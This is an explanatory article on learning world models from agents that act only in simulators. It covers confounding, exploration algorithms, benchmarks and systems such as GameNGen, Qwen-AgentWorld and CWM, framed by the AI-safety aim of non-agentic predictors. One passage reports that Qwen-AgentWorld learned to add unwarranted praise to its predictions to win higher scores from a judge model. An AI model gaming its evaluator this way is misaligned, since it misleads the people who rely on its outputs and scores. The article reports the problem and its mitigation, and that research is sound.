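# Learning World Models by Acting Only in Simulators

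## The proposal and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts the next observation from past events and the next action. Its knowledge of actions usually comes from something that acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person at the controls. People who worry about the safety of AI agents would like to get that knowledge without letting an agent act in the real world. They could try letting an agent act only inside a simulator, training a world model on the results, discarding the agent and deploying the model by itself. No author or laboratory has proposed this whole pipeline as its plan, but its parts come from robotics, reinforcement learning and AI safety.

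Suppose the model must predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cup slowly and horizontally at height *h* above the table. If the cup's base has radius *r* and the coefficient of friction between base and table is μ, the cup slides when μ*h* is less than *r* and tips when μ*h* is greater (the cup's weight cancels out). With a base radius of 3 cm and a push near the rim, at 9 cm, a smooth-bottomed cup with μ = 0.2 slides and a rubber-footed one with μ = 0.8 tips over. If the arm pushes at 2 cm instead, both cups slide.

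Suppose the training data is a thousand recordings of a human operator steering the arm. The operator knows which cups have rubber feet, which the camera does not show, and pushes those cups low so they don't tip. Every cup in the recordings slides, so a model that fits them perfectly will predict that a push near the rim always ends in a slide. If half the cups have rubber feet and the robot pushes a random cup near the rim, the true probability of a slide is one half. Another thousand recordings of the same operator would not help, because the operator chose the height of each push based on the same hidden feature that affects the outcome. A robot that chose the height by tossing a coin would discover the error within a few cups, but would spill some of them.

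Recordings might contain the missing information, for example in a careless operator's mistakes, a glimpse of a cup's underside or a physics textbook. The argument for acting is that nothing guarantees they will.

### Acting and predicting

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next, including the friction under the cup. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors pick up, such as a camera image that doesn't show the rubber foot. An action is whatever the agent can choose, here the height and force of a push. A reward is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the cup arrives upright and 0 if it does not. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to the action it takes. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

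With *o* for observations and *a* for actions, a world model is a conditional probability:

p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), where h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t).

The history h_t matters because one observation rarely reveals the state. If an earlier nudge met a lot of drag, the cup probably has a rubber foot, and a good model will adjust its prediction. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version that compresses the history into a latent state and also predicts the reward. It traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

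In the formula, "given action a_t" can mean either "in those cases in the data where a_t occurred" or "if someone makes a_t happen". The two meanings agree when whatever chose the actions knew nothing about the outcome beyond the history the model also sees. The coin toss, unlike the operator, meets this condition. An agent whose policy uses only the history that goes into the training data also meets it, provided that the agent actually tries the actions in question. This is a fairly precise reason to want an agent's data rather than just more data. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that an agent's experience clusters in the situations where decisions depend on the prediction, so the model becomes accurate where accuracy matters. The paper also distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state, from the agent, which selects the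 action.

### Agency and the Scientist AI

To get rid of the agent, it helps to know what makes something an agent. LawZero, the nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched to work on safe-by-design AI, describes agency in terms of three pillars, each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains them for general readers.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply fits its data is not, but it acquires a preference if its designer gives errors on one class double weight. Intelligence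 is the ability to gain knowledge and use it in learning, memory and reasoning.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system poses the dangers they describe only if it has intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act. They conclude that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. Their design, the Scientist AI, keeps intelligence and cuts back the other two. From here on, "non-agentic" describes a system that has no goals of its own and few means to act, however much it knows.

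The Scientist AI consists of an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to judge. Before training, a step called contextualization turns most text into records of who said what. For example, "This cup is stable" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this cup is stable", which is true whether or not the cup is stable. The cup's stability is left as an unknown to infer. The estimator is then trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, P_n(·) = P_0(·|D_n). P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world that favours short descriptions, D_n is a fixed dataset of *n* records, and P_n weights each model by its prior probability and by how well it explains the records.

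The system performs no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write in a note that if two theories fit all past data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not seek to find out which is right. Observations made after deployment can enter only a later training run. Training also gives the estimator no signal about the downstream effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. The 2025 paper distinguishes this design from a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulator. The pipeline examined here therefore borrows LawZero's aim and vocabulary but departs from its method at the first step.

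### Three positions on where knowledge of actions comes from

LawZero holds that observation is enough if the data meet a certain condition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states it formally: as the dataset grows, the information it carries about the causal model must approach the information that all observable variables together could carry. The dataset includes medical studies, replicated measurements and the outputs of programs, so the predictor learns from many interventions that people made, without intervening itself. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also foresaw a cycle in which the AI proposes informative experiments, humans perform or simulate them, and the results join the data. The condition concerns the limit of unlimited data, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether any finite dataset contains enough information to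 recognise the relevant hazards.

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without either taking actions or making causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and humans are usually right in the causal language they use. Another answered that a system relying on human causal language would be an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist. The cup example partly supports each view. Time order doesn't help, since the push comes first whether the cup slides or tips. But human language helps a lot, because people have written plenty about rubber feet and tall cups. There may be no such writing about a newly invented gripper or an unfamiliar material.

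Some experimental evidence comes from CausaLab, a test environment that Yang, Song and colleagues present in *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*. Each episode hides a freshly sampled causal model, so an AI system cannot succeed by reciting facts from memory. Working from observations alone on models with six variables, GPT-5.2-high, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, got 92% of the task answers right. Its reconstruction of the causal links scored only 0.47 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a system finds all the true links and adds no false ones. Letting the system choose interventions improved the reconstruction, but intervening without any observational records remained hard even for strong models. A causal model with the wrong links can predict well until somebody intervenes in a new way, as happened with the operator's recordings. This is weaker evidence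 against LawZero than it looks, because GPT-5.2 is not a Scientist AI and the hidden models were built to make background knowledge useless, whereas LawZero relies on having a great deal of it.

The opposite position is that a learner must act in the world. Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading figures in reinforcement learning, defend it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* and make two arguments that matter here. The first is that human data are running out in the domains that matter most, and that imitation cannot take a system past what humans already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

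Silver and Sutton's second argument is that an AI system trained on human reasoning can inherit its errors. Three centuries ago, such a system would have thought about physics in Newtonian terms. People got beyond frameworks like that by running experiments and revising their principles, and a system without that feedback becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver and Sutton want a world model too, but one that belongs to the agent and that the agent keeps correcting. They accept that their approach increases certain safety risks, since an agent that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in.

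The two arguments support slightly different conclusions. AlphaProof acted only inside a program whose rules are exactly the rules of mathematics, so it shows that interaction is valuable but is little evidence about whether the interaction must be with the physical world. The argument from error does require interaction with the physical world, because a simulator built on Newtonian mechanics will never produce an observation that contradicts Newton. Silver and Sutton are doubtful about simulators. They say the agents that mastered Go, poker and StarCraft in simulation did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

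An intermediate position is that acting in a simulator is enough. Bengio and colleagues' discussion of Go in the 2025 paper gives this some support. The rules fit on a page of code, and AlphaGo surpassed human players because it could train on games generated from those rules instead of on human games alone. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes something close to the second half of the pipeline. Researchers would run a detailed physical simulation in a small volume, train a neural network to predict what happens there, and then search the trained model for interventions that would produce, for example, a chemical compound with a desired property. This process doesn't include an agent that looks for informative situations.

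### The third position as four claims

The simulator is a program, written by hand or learned from data, that computes the results of actions in place of the real world. The exploring agent produces the training data by choosing actions inside the simulator. The predictor is the world model that developers keep using after they discard the exploring agent. Confined agency is goal-directed action that happens only inside a simulator and only during training. The position that confined agency is enough consists of four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

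1. Simulated action teaches interaction. A model trained on an agent's simulated pushes has to learn what pushing does, including the push near the rim of a rubber-footed cup, which the operator never made. That depends on what the agent tries as well as on what the simulator can compute.

2. The predictor can do without the agent. The agent's skill at finding informative pushes, or at recovering from a bad one, may sit in its policy and not in the world model. If so, discarding the agent discards part of the interactive competence too.

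3. What the predictor learned holds in reality. If a programmer gave every simulated cup a friction coefficient of 0.2, no cup ever tips at a height of 9 cm, and the agent can push a million of them without discovering the mistake. Someone has to compare the simulator with real cups, and somebody or something may have to push those.

4. The deployed system has no goals. Training on the behaviour of a goal-directed agent might leave traces of its goals in the predictor. And a predictor without any can still end up inside a planner, a procedure that tries action sequences in a world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. The claim therefore has to cover the whole system in use and not only the network at its centre.

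## How acting in a simulator trains a world model

The claim that a model can learn about interaction from simulated actions depends on a training loop. Suppose the simulator contains a robot arm, a table and an unlimited supply of cups, half of them with rubber feet. The exploring agent picks an action, such as a push at 9 cm. The simulator computes the forces and returns the next observation, such as an image of a cup on its side. The training program stores the history, the action and the new observation as one record. After some number of pushes, it trains the world model on these records, adjusting the parameters so that the model gives higher probability to what happened. The agent then seeks out situations that the model still predicts badly, and the loop repeats.

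With θ for the parameters and N for the number of records, training minimises the average loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

A model's loss on a record is 0.11 if it gave probability 0.9 to the result that occurred, and 2.30 if it gave that result 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability for each result equals the frequency with which that result followed the same history and action in the records.

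An image classifier can have the same loss, but here the agent's policy determines which records exist. If one record in a thousand shows a rubber-footed cup tipping, assigning that result a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.0023 to the model's average loss, so training does little to correct the mistake. Sending the agent into situations the model predicts poorly makes such records more common, so the same mistake adds more to the average loss. It also makes the agent's behaviour depend on the model's errors, which complicates the claim that the deployed system has no goals.

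### A hidden cause, with numbers

The operator in the earlier example never pushed a rubber-footed cup near the rim. Suppose instead that a slightly careless operator handles 1,000 cups and chooses the wrong height for one in ten. We can then calculate how misleading the recordings are.

| | Pushed near the rim | Pushed low |
|---|---|---|
| 500 smooth cups | 450, none tip | 50, none tip |
| 500 rubber-footed cups | 50, all tip | 450, none tip |

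Of the 500 cups that the operator pushed near the rim, 50 tipped. A model whose input includes the push but not the foot will therefore learn that a push near the rim tips a cup with probability 0.1, even though the true probability is still one half.

The do-notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, gives the two meanings of "given an action" separate symbols. P(tip | rim) refers to the cups that somebody happened to push near the rim, and P(tip | do(rim)) to what happens if somebody sets the push there, whatever would otherwise have determined its height. With *f* for the kind of foot:

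P(tip | rim) = Σ_f P(f | rim) · P(tip | rim, f) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

P(tip | do(rim)) = Σ_f P(f) · P(tip | rim, f) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Both lines use the same physics and differ only in their weights. Rubber feet were rare among the rim pushes because of what the operator knew. The foot is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome.

If the agent in the simulator chooses the height of each push by tossing a coin, rubber feet are as common among cups pushed near the rim as among cups in general, so P(f | rim) = P(f) and the two formulas give the same answer. In 1,000 simulated pushes, the agent will push about 500 cups near the rim and tip about 250 of them. This gives an estimated tipping probability of 0.5 for pushes near the rim, with a standard error of about 0.02.

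The loss on the recordings does not reveal the error. On the operator's rim pushes, the model that predicts 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, while a model that predicts the correct 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training on the recordings will therefore push a correct model towards the wrong answer. On the coin-toss data, the wrong model has the higher loss, at 1.20 compared with 0.69 for the correct one.

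If the recordings had included each cup's kind of foot, a developer could have computed the second formula directly from them. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this correction, called backdoor adjustment, as a way to remove confounding from a model before optimising a policy in it. The adjustment requires a record of the common cause, here the kind of foot, and at least a few rim pushes of rubber-footed cups, but the perfectly careful operator's recordings contain neither.

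The same problem can occur in a simulator. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies world models that leave out part of what the agent observes, usually to save computation. It shows that the omitted observations can confound such a model if the agent used them to choose its actions, and that planning with the model can then go wrong. Suppose developers speed up exploration by letting the agent read each cup's friction coefficient from the simulator's memory. The agent will soon push like the operator, and a predictor that sees only images will make the operator's mistake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this kind of model is not robust to a change in the policy that chooses the actions. That policy will change, because whoever uses the predictor will not act like the agent that trained it. Developers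 can avoid the problem by giving the predictor everything the agent's policy used, or by making enough of the actions random.

A simulator learned from recordings can contain the confounding in those recordings. If it was trained on the operator's thousand pushes, it will tip one simulated cup in ten when the agent pushes at random near the rim. The coin toss then lets the agent measure the simulator's response correctly, but that response is already confounded by the operator's choices.

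### Exploring without a task

Random actions are enough to learn what a single push does, but they rarely reach interesting states that require a long sequence of actions. If a simulated cupboard opens only after twenty correct choices in a row, each between two moves, an agent that chooses at random will open it about once in a million attempts. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach the far corner of an environment. The agent therefore needs a way to tell where it has more to learn.

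Prediction error is an obvious reward signal, but it can trap the agent. If the simulated table also has a die on it, the agent may throw the die forever, because no model can predict the next throw. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) instead trains several predictive models on the same experience and rewards the agent for reaching situations in which their predictions differ. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this reward in an agent called Plan2Explore, which learns a world model from images and plans its exploration inside it.

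Plan2Explore compresses each image into a list of 1,024 numbers and trains a world model on the sequence. Alongside it, K = 5 small networks learn to predict the next list from the model's current state *s* and the action *a*. If μ_k is the prediction of network *k* and μ̄ is the average of the five, the agent's reward is their variance:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (μ_k(s, a) − μ̄)².

For example, five networks might predict that a familiar push will move a cup by 10, 10, 11, 10 and 9 cm. The variance is 0.5, so the agent has little reason to try that push. For an unfamiliar push, they might predict 4, 18, 11, 2 and 15 cm. The average is still 10 cm, but the variance is 47.5, so the push is worth trying. With the die, all five networks eventually predict the average throw, 3.5. The reward disappears because their predictions match, even though they are wrong on every throw.

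Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from expected information gain, the amount that an observation is expected to reveal about the model's unknown parameters *w*. It equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if *w* were known:

I(o′; w | s, a) = H(o′ | s, a) − H(o′ | w, s, a).

Here *o′* is the encoded next observation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is noise like the die's. Plan2Explore treats the noise as constant, so seeking information means seeking situations where the networks' predictions differ widely.

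The agent learns its exploration policy from rollouts in the world model, without taking extra steps in the environment. This lets it head for places it has never visited but expects to be informative. An agent rewarded only for novelty it has already encountered will return to places that are no longer novel. Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with a version that could not plan more than one step beyond its past experience. On a task where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" must run, Plan2Explore scored 784 out of a possible 1,000, while the restricted version scored 9.

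To test what the world model had learned, the researchers first let the agent explore for 3.5 million steps without any task. They then supplied a reward function, trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model, and ran that policy in the environment with no further training. The average score across 20 tasks was 564, compared with 342 when the world model was trained on data from random actions and 489 when the data came from an agent rewarded for prediction error. Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout its training, averaged 695.

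The results behind this average vary widely by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, but scored 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged one walk. On three tasks with a robotic finger, random actions produced better data than Plan2Explore did.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to a predictor that has to answer many different questions. Sekar and colleagues reused the data that Dreamer had collected while learning to make the cheetah run forward, applying it to three other tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The results were about as poor as with random exploration, while Plan2Explore's data worked for all four tasks. An agent with one goal collects data on what that goal requires, which leaves gaps elsewhere in its world model. All of these environments were physics simulations, so Plan2Explore already does the first half of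 the pipeline, but the researchers tested it only in the simulator where it had trained.

### How much exploration is enough

Disagreement among five networks is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the agent has explored enough when it stops. Jin and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a much simpler setting, in which the environment has finitely many states (S) and actions (A), and every episode lasts H steps.

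The framework has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for some number of episodes and receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act, and someone, possibly an adversary, supplies a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent must use only the stored data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. With probability at least 1 − p, it must succeed for all the reward functions supplied, however many there are, including ones chosen after seeing its earlier policies.

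The algorithm invents its own goals. For each state and each step, it gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, and a standard reinforcement-learning method finds policies that get there. On arrival the agent picks an action at random. After running a random mixture of these policies for many episodes, the learner estimates each transition by counting:

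P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

This table is a world model, and an ordinary planner can use it with any reward function. Some states may be so hard to reach that the data barely covers them. The proof shows that the learner can ignore these states, because a state that every policy is very unlikely to reach cannot contribute much to the expected reward. For the same reason, the guarantee does not apply when starting from one of those states.

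The number of episodes that suffices is at most

c · [ H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε ], with ι = log(SAH/(pε)),

where c is a constant that the paper does not specify. Take 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.1. The left-hand term comes to about 580 million episodes and the right-hand term to about 12 trillion, both before multiplying by c. Jin and colleagues describe their algorithm as nearly optimal because the left-hand term matches a lower bound, S²AH²/ε², in its dependence on S, A and ε. In this example the lower bound is about 500,000 episodes, again up to a constant. The left-hand term dominates only when ε is below roughly 1/(S²H²ι²), which here is about one millionth.

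So the formula mainly shows how the number of episodes grows, and for small problems it is a very loose guide to actual running time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several later algorithms with far lower powers of S and H. The factor S² is more fundamental. If the agent knows its single reward function in advance, the number of episodes it needs grows only as S, so preparing for every possible reward function takes about S times as many episodes, which in the example means about 500,000 instead of 50,000. For camera images the number of states is so large that bounds of this kind are not useful, and developers have to rely on networks that generalise from the states they have seen to similar ones.

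Much of the difficulty arises because an agent must reach a state before it can try anything there. A simulator can often remove this requirement, because a programmer can load any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an algorithm for this case, which repeatedly finds the state and action where its uncertainty is greatest, queries the simulator for the result, and adds that result to the data. The algorithm needs a rule for choosing the next query but no policy for reaching distant states. Where a simulator allows this, the pipeline may need much less agency than "exploring agent" suggests, so there is less to confine.

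### Testing the model on new questions

A model can predict well along the paths an agent took and still fail on questions about the environment as a whole, such as whether one state is reachable from another. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a protocol called WorldTest to measure this. In the interaction phase, a person or an AI system explores an unfamiliar environment freely and without rewards. The explorer can reset the environment at any time and decides when it has learned enough. It knows what type of test will follow but not the specific question. In the test phase, the protocol changes the environment or what can be observed of it, and sets a goal. WorldTest can compare people with programs because it scores only behaviour and never inspects the model.

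AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including versions of plant growth, sandcastle building and the game of Nim. Each world has three kinds of test, for a total of 129 problems.

- In masked-frame prediction, the explorer watches a sequence of grids with parts hidden and chooses the correct content of the last one from six options.
- In change detection, one rule of the environment changes partway through, and the explorer must name the earliest step at which this shows. Formally, this is the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible under the old rules.
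- In planning, the explorer must bring part of the grid into a given configuration, now without resets.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models. The human score was 90.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. The comparison favors people, because the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. In a later version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on masked frames and 19.8% on change detection. An agent that acts at random for up to a thousand steps reaches the planning goal in about 40% of its attempts, so the planning score is less impressive than it looks.

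People and models explored differently before the test began. About one in eight of the distinct actions people tried was a reset, and another one in eight was doing nothing, which reveals what the world does on its own. For each of the five models, resets and waiting together made up less than 7%. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it, as an experimenter would when varying one thing at a time. People also triggered 92.5% of the rules in each environment's program, while the models triggered 69% to 83%. For four of the five models, triggering more rules went with a significantly higher score. But o3 had the highest score of the five even though Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more rules, so seeing a rule operate does not guarantee learning it. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept relying on a rule after noticing observations that contradicted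 it.

Newer systems have overtaken these models, and results from another benchmark suggest that this kind of exploration is now possible. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 1% for both models on games that are not fully public. In one common failure, a model correctly identified an action's local effect but built a false theory of the game around it.

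In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got very different results by having a language model write its world model explicitly, as a computer program. Software replays every past action through the program and reports any wrong predictions. It also uses the program to search for plans, and stops a plan as soon as an observation differs from the program's prediction. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with its usual coding tools. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. The public games may be easier than the restricted ones, and Zeng and colleagues did not test Schema on AutumnBench.

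They also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes reduced the score to 58.8%. Removing the check of each prediction against the action's result reduced it the most, to 52.4%. In one game, the system without this check assumed that a refuelling station was reusable and kept this assumption for 42 actions after the first evidence against it.

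### What a simulator's output cannot contain

Having a correct model of an environment is not enough to answer questions about it. In one game, Schema without its planning tools had a program that passed all 252 checks against past observations, yet it took 233 actions to finish a level that the full system finished in 65. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the source code of every AutumnBench environment. It could run the code 10,000 times to predict a masked frame and search for plans of up to ten actions, but it still scored significantly below people on all three kinds of test.

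The code determined the answers to these problems, at least up to chance, and the program lacked a good enough way to work them out. Training a world model in a simulator addresses this kind of ignorance. It cannot address ignorance about whether the code is right. Let W stand for the facts about the real world, C for the simulator's code, and D for the data that an agent collects by running it. Once C is known, D depends only on the simulator's random numbers and the agent's choices. If neither of these brings in outside information, then

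I(W; D | C) = 0,

which means that somebody who has the code and unlimited time to run it learns nothing further about the world from the data. The condition on the agent matters in practice. A language model that has read about kitchens may handle simulated cups the way people handle real ones, and the records will then contain some of what it read. The simulator's responses still add nothing to that.

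Go shows how much a program can learn within this limit. The rules determine the best move in every position, but there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so nobody can find the best moves by checking them all. *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero* (Zhang, Chen and Peng, 2018) describes how AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Self-play could teach it only what the rules already implied. For example, White receives points in Go to compensate for moving second, 7.5 under one common set of rules and 6.5 under another. A program that trains with 7.5 cannot learn which number the next tournament uses, however many games it plays against itself.

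AlphaZero learned a lot from data that, in the classical sense, contained no new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains how this is possible by taking the learner's limited computing power into account. In classical information theory, a deterministic program cannot increase the information in its input. But it can for a learner with limited computing power, because the output may contain regularities that the learner could never have worked out from the input. The paper calls the amount of structure that such a learner can extract "epiplexity", and measures it separately from whatever looks random to the learner. Its examples include cellular automata, in which a fixed rule computes each row of black and white cells from the row before. Rule 15 produces little structure or apparent randomness, and rule 30 produces mostly apparent randomness. Rule 54 is just as short, but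 it produces a lot of structure as well as apparent randomness. By this standard, a simulator is worth acting in if its output, like rule 54's, has a lot of structure to learn.

The cup simulator's code contains a friction coefficient of 0.8, a base radius of 3 cm and the laws of mechanics. From the results of many pushes, a model can learn that a rubber-footed cup tips when the arm pushes it more than 3.75 cm above the table, although no programmer entered that number. The model's estimate that half of all rim pushes tip the cup, however, only reflects the share of rubber-footed cups that the programmer chose. If a fifth of the cups in a real kitchen have rubber feet, the true probability is 0.2, but the model will still predict 0.5.

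## Keeping the predictor and discarding the agent

When exploration ends, the developers have the agent, which can push cups, and a log of everything it did. They want a model that can predict what pushes do without the agent. They can either train the model on the log and delete the agent, or query the agent and infer from its choices what information it must contain about the results of its actions.

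### Training on the agent's log

A log alternates between observations and actions, so its probability is a product with two terms for each step:

p(log) = p(o_1) · Π_t π(a_t | h_t) · p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

The policy π describes how the agent chooses actions, and p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) describes how the environment responds. The model learns how the environment responds if the training loss counts only errors in predicted observations. If the loss also counts errors in predicted actions, the model learns to imitate the agent, and somebody can then run it as an agent.

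*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example in which the agent is discarded entirely. The researchers had a reinforcement-learning agent play the 1993 shooting game Doom for 50 million steps, with a reward designed to produce varied, human-like behaviour instead of a high score. They recorded all of its training, from random key presses to skilled play, and used 70 million examples from the recordings to retrain Stable Diffusion, an image generator that normally works from a text description. The resulting model, GameNGen, generates the next frame from the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, about three seconds of play. A person at the keyboard supplies the actions in place of the agent.

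When GameNGen predicts one frame from real earlier frames, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of image similarity; higher is better) is 29.4 decibels. That corresponds to a typical error of about 9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG. Longer runs are harder because the model must predict from its own earlier frames. Without noise added to the earlier frames during training, the picture degraded severely within 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. Adding random noise fixed this because the model learned to correct flawed input.

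Ten people then compared three-second clips of the game with clips that GameNGen had generated after five to ten minutes of play. They identified the real game half the time, no better than guessing. But they watched the clips instead of playing, so the test mostly measured whether the frames looked right, and much less whether the frames responded correctly to the keys. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the difference within seconds of playing.

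Valevski and colleagues also trained a version on random key presses. On recordings of human play, the two versions predicted a single frame almost equally well, scoring 25.1 decibels with the agent's data and 24.4 with the random data. After three seconds of predicting from their own frames, they scored 19.0 and 16.8. The gap was widest at a medium distance from the starting point, where the agent had often been and random play had not.

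GameNGen makes two kinds of mistakes because of the agent. It generates wrong results in parts of the game that the agent never explored. And if the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because an enemy was usually present when the agent fired. In the notation used for the cups, P(enemy | shoot) is high in the log, while P(enemy | do(shoot)) should be no higher than usual. The agent also had the in-game map as input and GameNGen did not, so the log doesn't meet the condition that guarantees the two probabilities agree.

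### Predicting the results of actions in text

Text allows a stricter test than images because a predicted response can be checked word for word against the real one. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o act in four text environments. They recorded 40,000 episodes in each of three environments and 70,000 in the fourth, keeping both failures and successes. For a fifth environment, they used a public dataset. They fine-tuned two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response.

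In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 99.87% of responses exactly. It scored 98.6% in SciWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, and 79% in WebShop, an online store. In the text adventures of TextWorld it scored 71%, although some of its errors were probably correct answers worded differently. On StableToolBench, which records the output of many software tools, it scored 49%. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. These two scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a hidden cause like the rubber foot.

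To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues let seven agents act inside the predictor and then replayed the same actions in the original environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when acting there directly. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the predictor succeeded as often as actions chosen in the original environment. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the predictor had to invent search results. Starting from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop from 0.56 to almost 1.

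The predictor could be unreliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, completed every TextWorld game inside the predictor, but the same actions worked in only 69% of the original games. In SciWorld, a predictor trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes gave GPT-4o-mini a ratio of 0.49. Training instead on 1,000 episodes from each of four different agents raised that ratio to 0.81, but GPT-4.1's ratio stayed at 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

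*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It uses more than ten million logs of agents and people working with command lines, code, search engines, websites, phone apps, desktop programs and other software tools. Most of the acting took place in containers and virtual machines run by the team. Some evidently took place on live websites, since the team discarded recordings containing CAPTCHAs.

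The team removed the agents' reasoning from the logs and trained the model to predict only the environment's responses, with the actions as input. After ordinary next-word training, they trained it on about 7,000 examples of reasoning about what a response would be. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another language model scored its predictions on five qualities, and for some of the data a program checked whether the prediction was right.

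Qwen-AgentWorld predicted responses better than existing frontier models on the team's own benchmark. The benchmark scores the same five qualities that the training rewarded, which favours a model trained this way. Factual accuracy improved more than any other quality during reinforcement learning but remained the weakest. Its weakness is unsurprising, since a search engine's answer depends on facts that the earlier steps of a log may not contain.

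In the final stage, the model also began to insert praise into its predicted responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge gave such text higher scores even when it did not make the predictions more accurate. The team limited this with program checks and with exact matching wherever only one response was correct. Training a model only to assign high probability to recorded responses does not reward such additions, because praise that is not in the records raises the loss.

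*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, whose training data shows how easily an agent can be reintroduced. Part of the data comes from more than 120 million Python functions that Meta ran line by line, recording the local variables at each step. The action in this part is the next line of code, so no agent chooses it. Another part consists of three million logs of language models acting as agents to repair software, which Meta had often broken deliberately by deleting a function or swapping two variables. Meta kept the failed repairs because they also show how software responds.

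The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a test of predicting what short programs return. But Meta trained it to predict the agents' turns as well as the environment's, so it learned the policy in the formula above along with the environment. Meta also left half of the environment's responses out of the loss because they were repetitive. Although Meta had discarded the agents that produced the logs, it then used reinforcement learning to turn the model into a new coding agent, which solved 65.8% of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

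### Reading the model out of the agent

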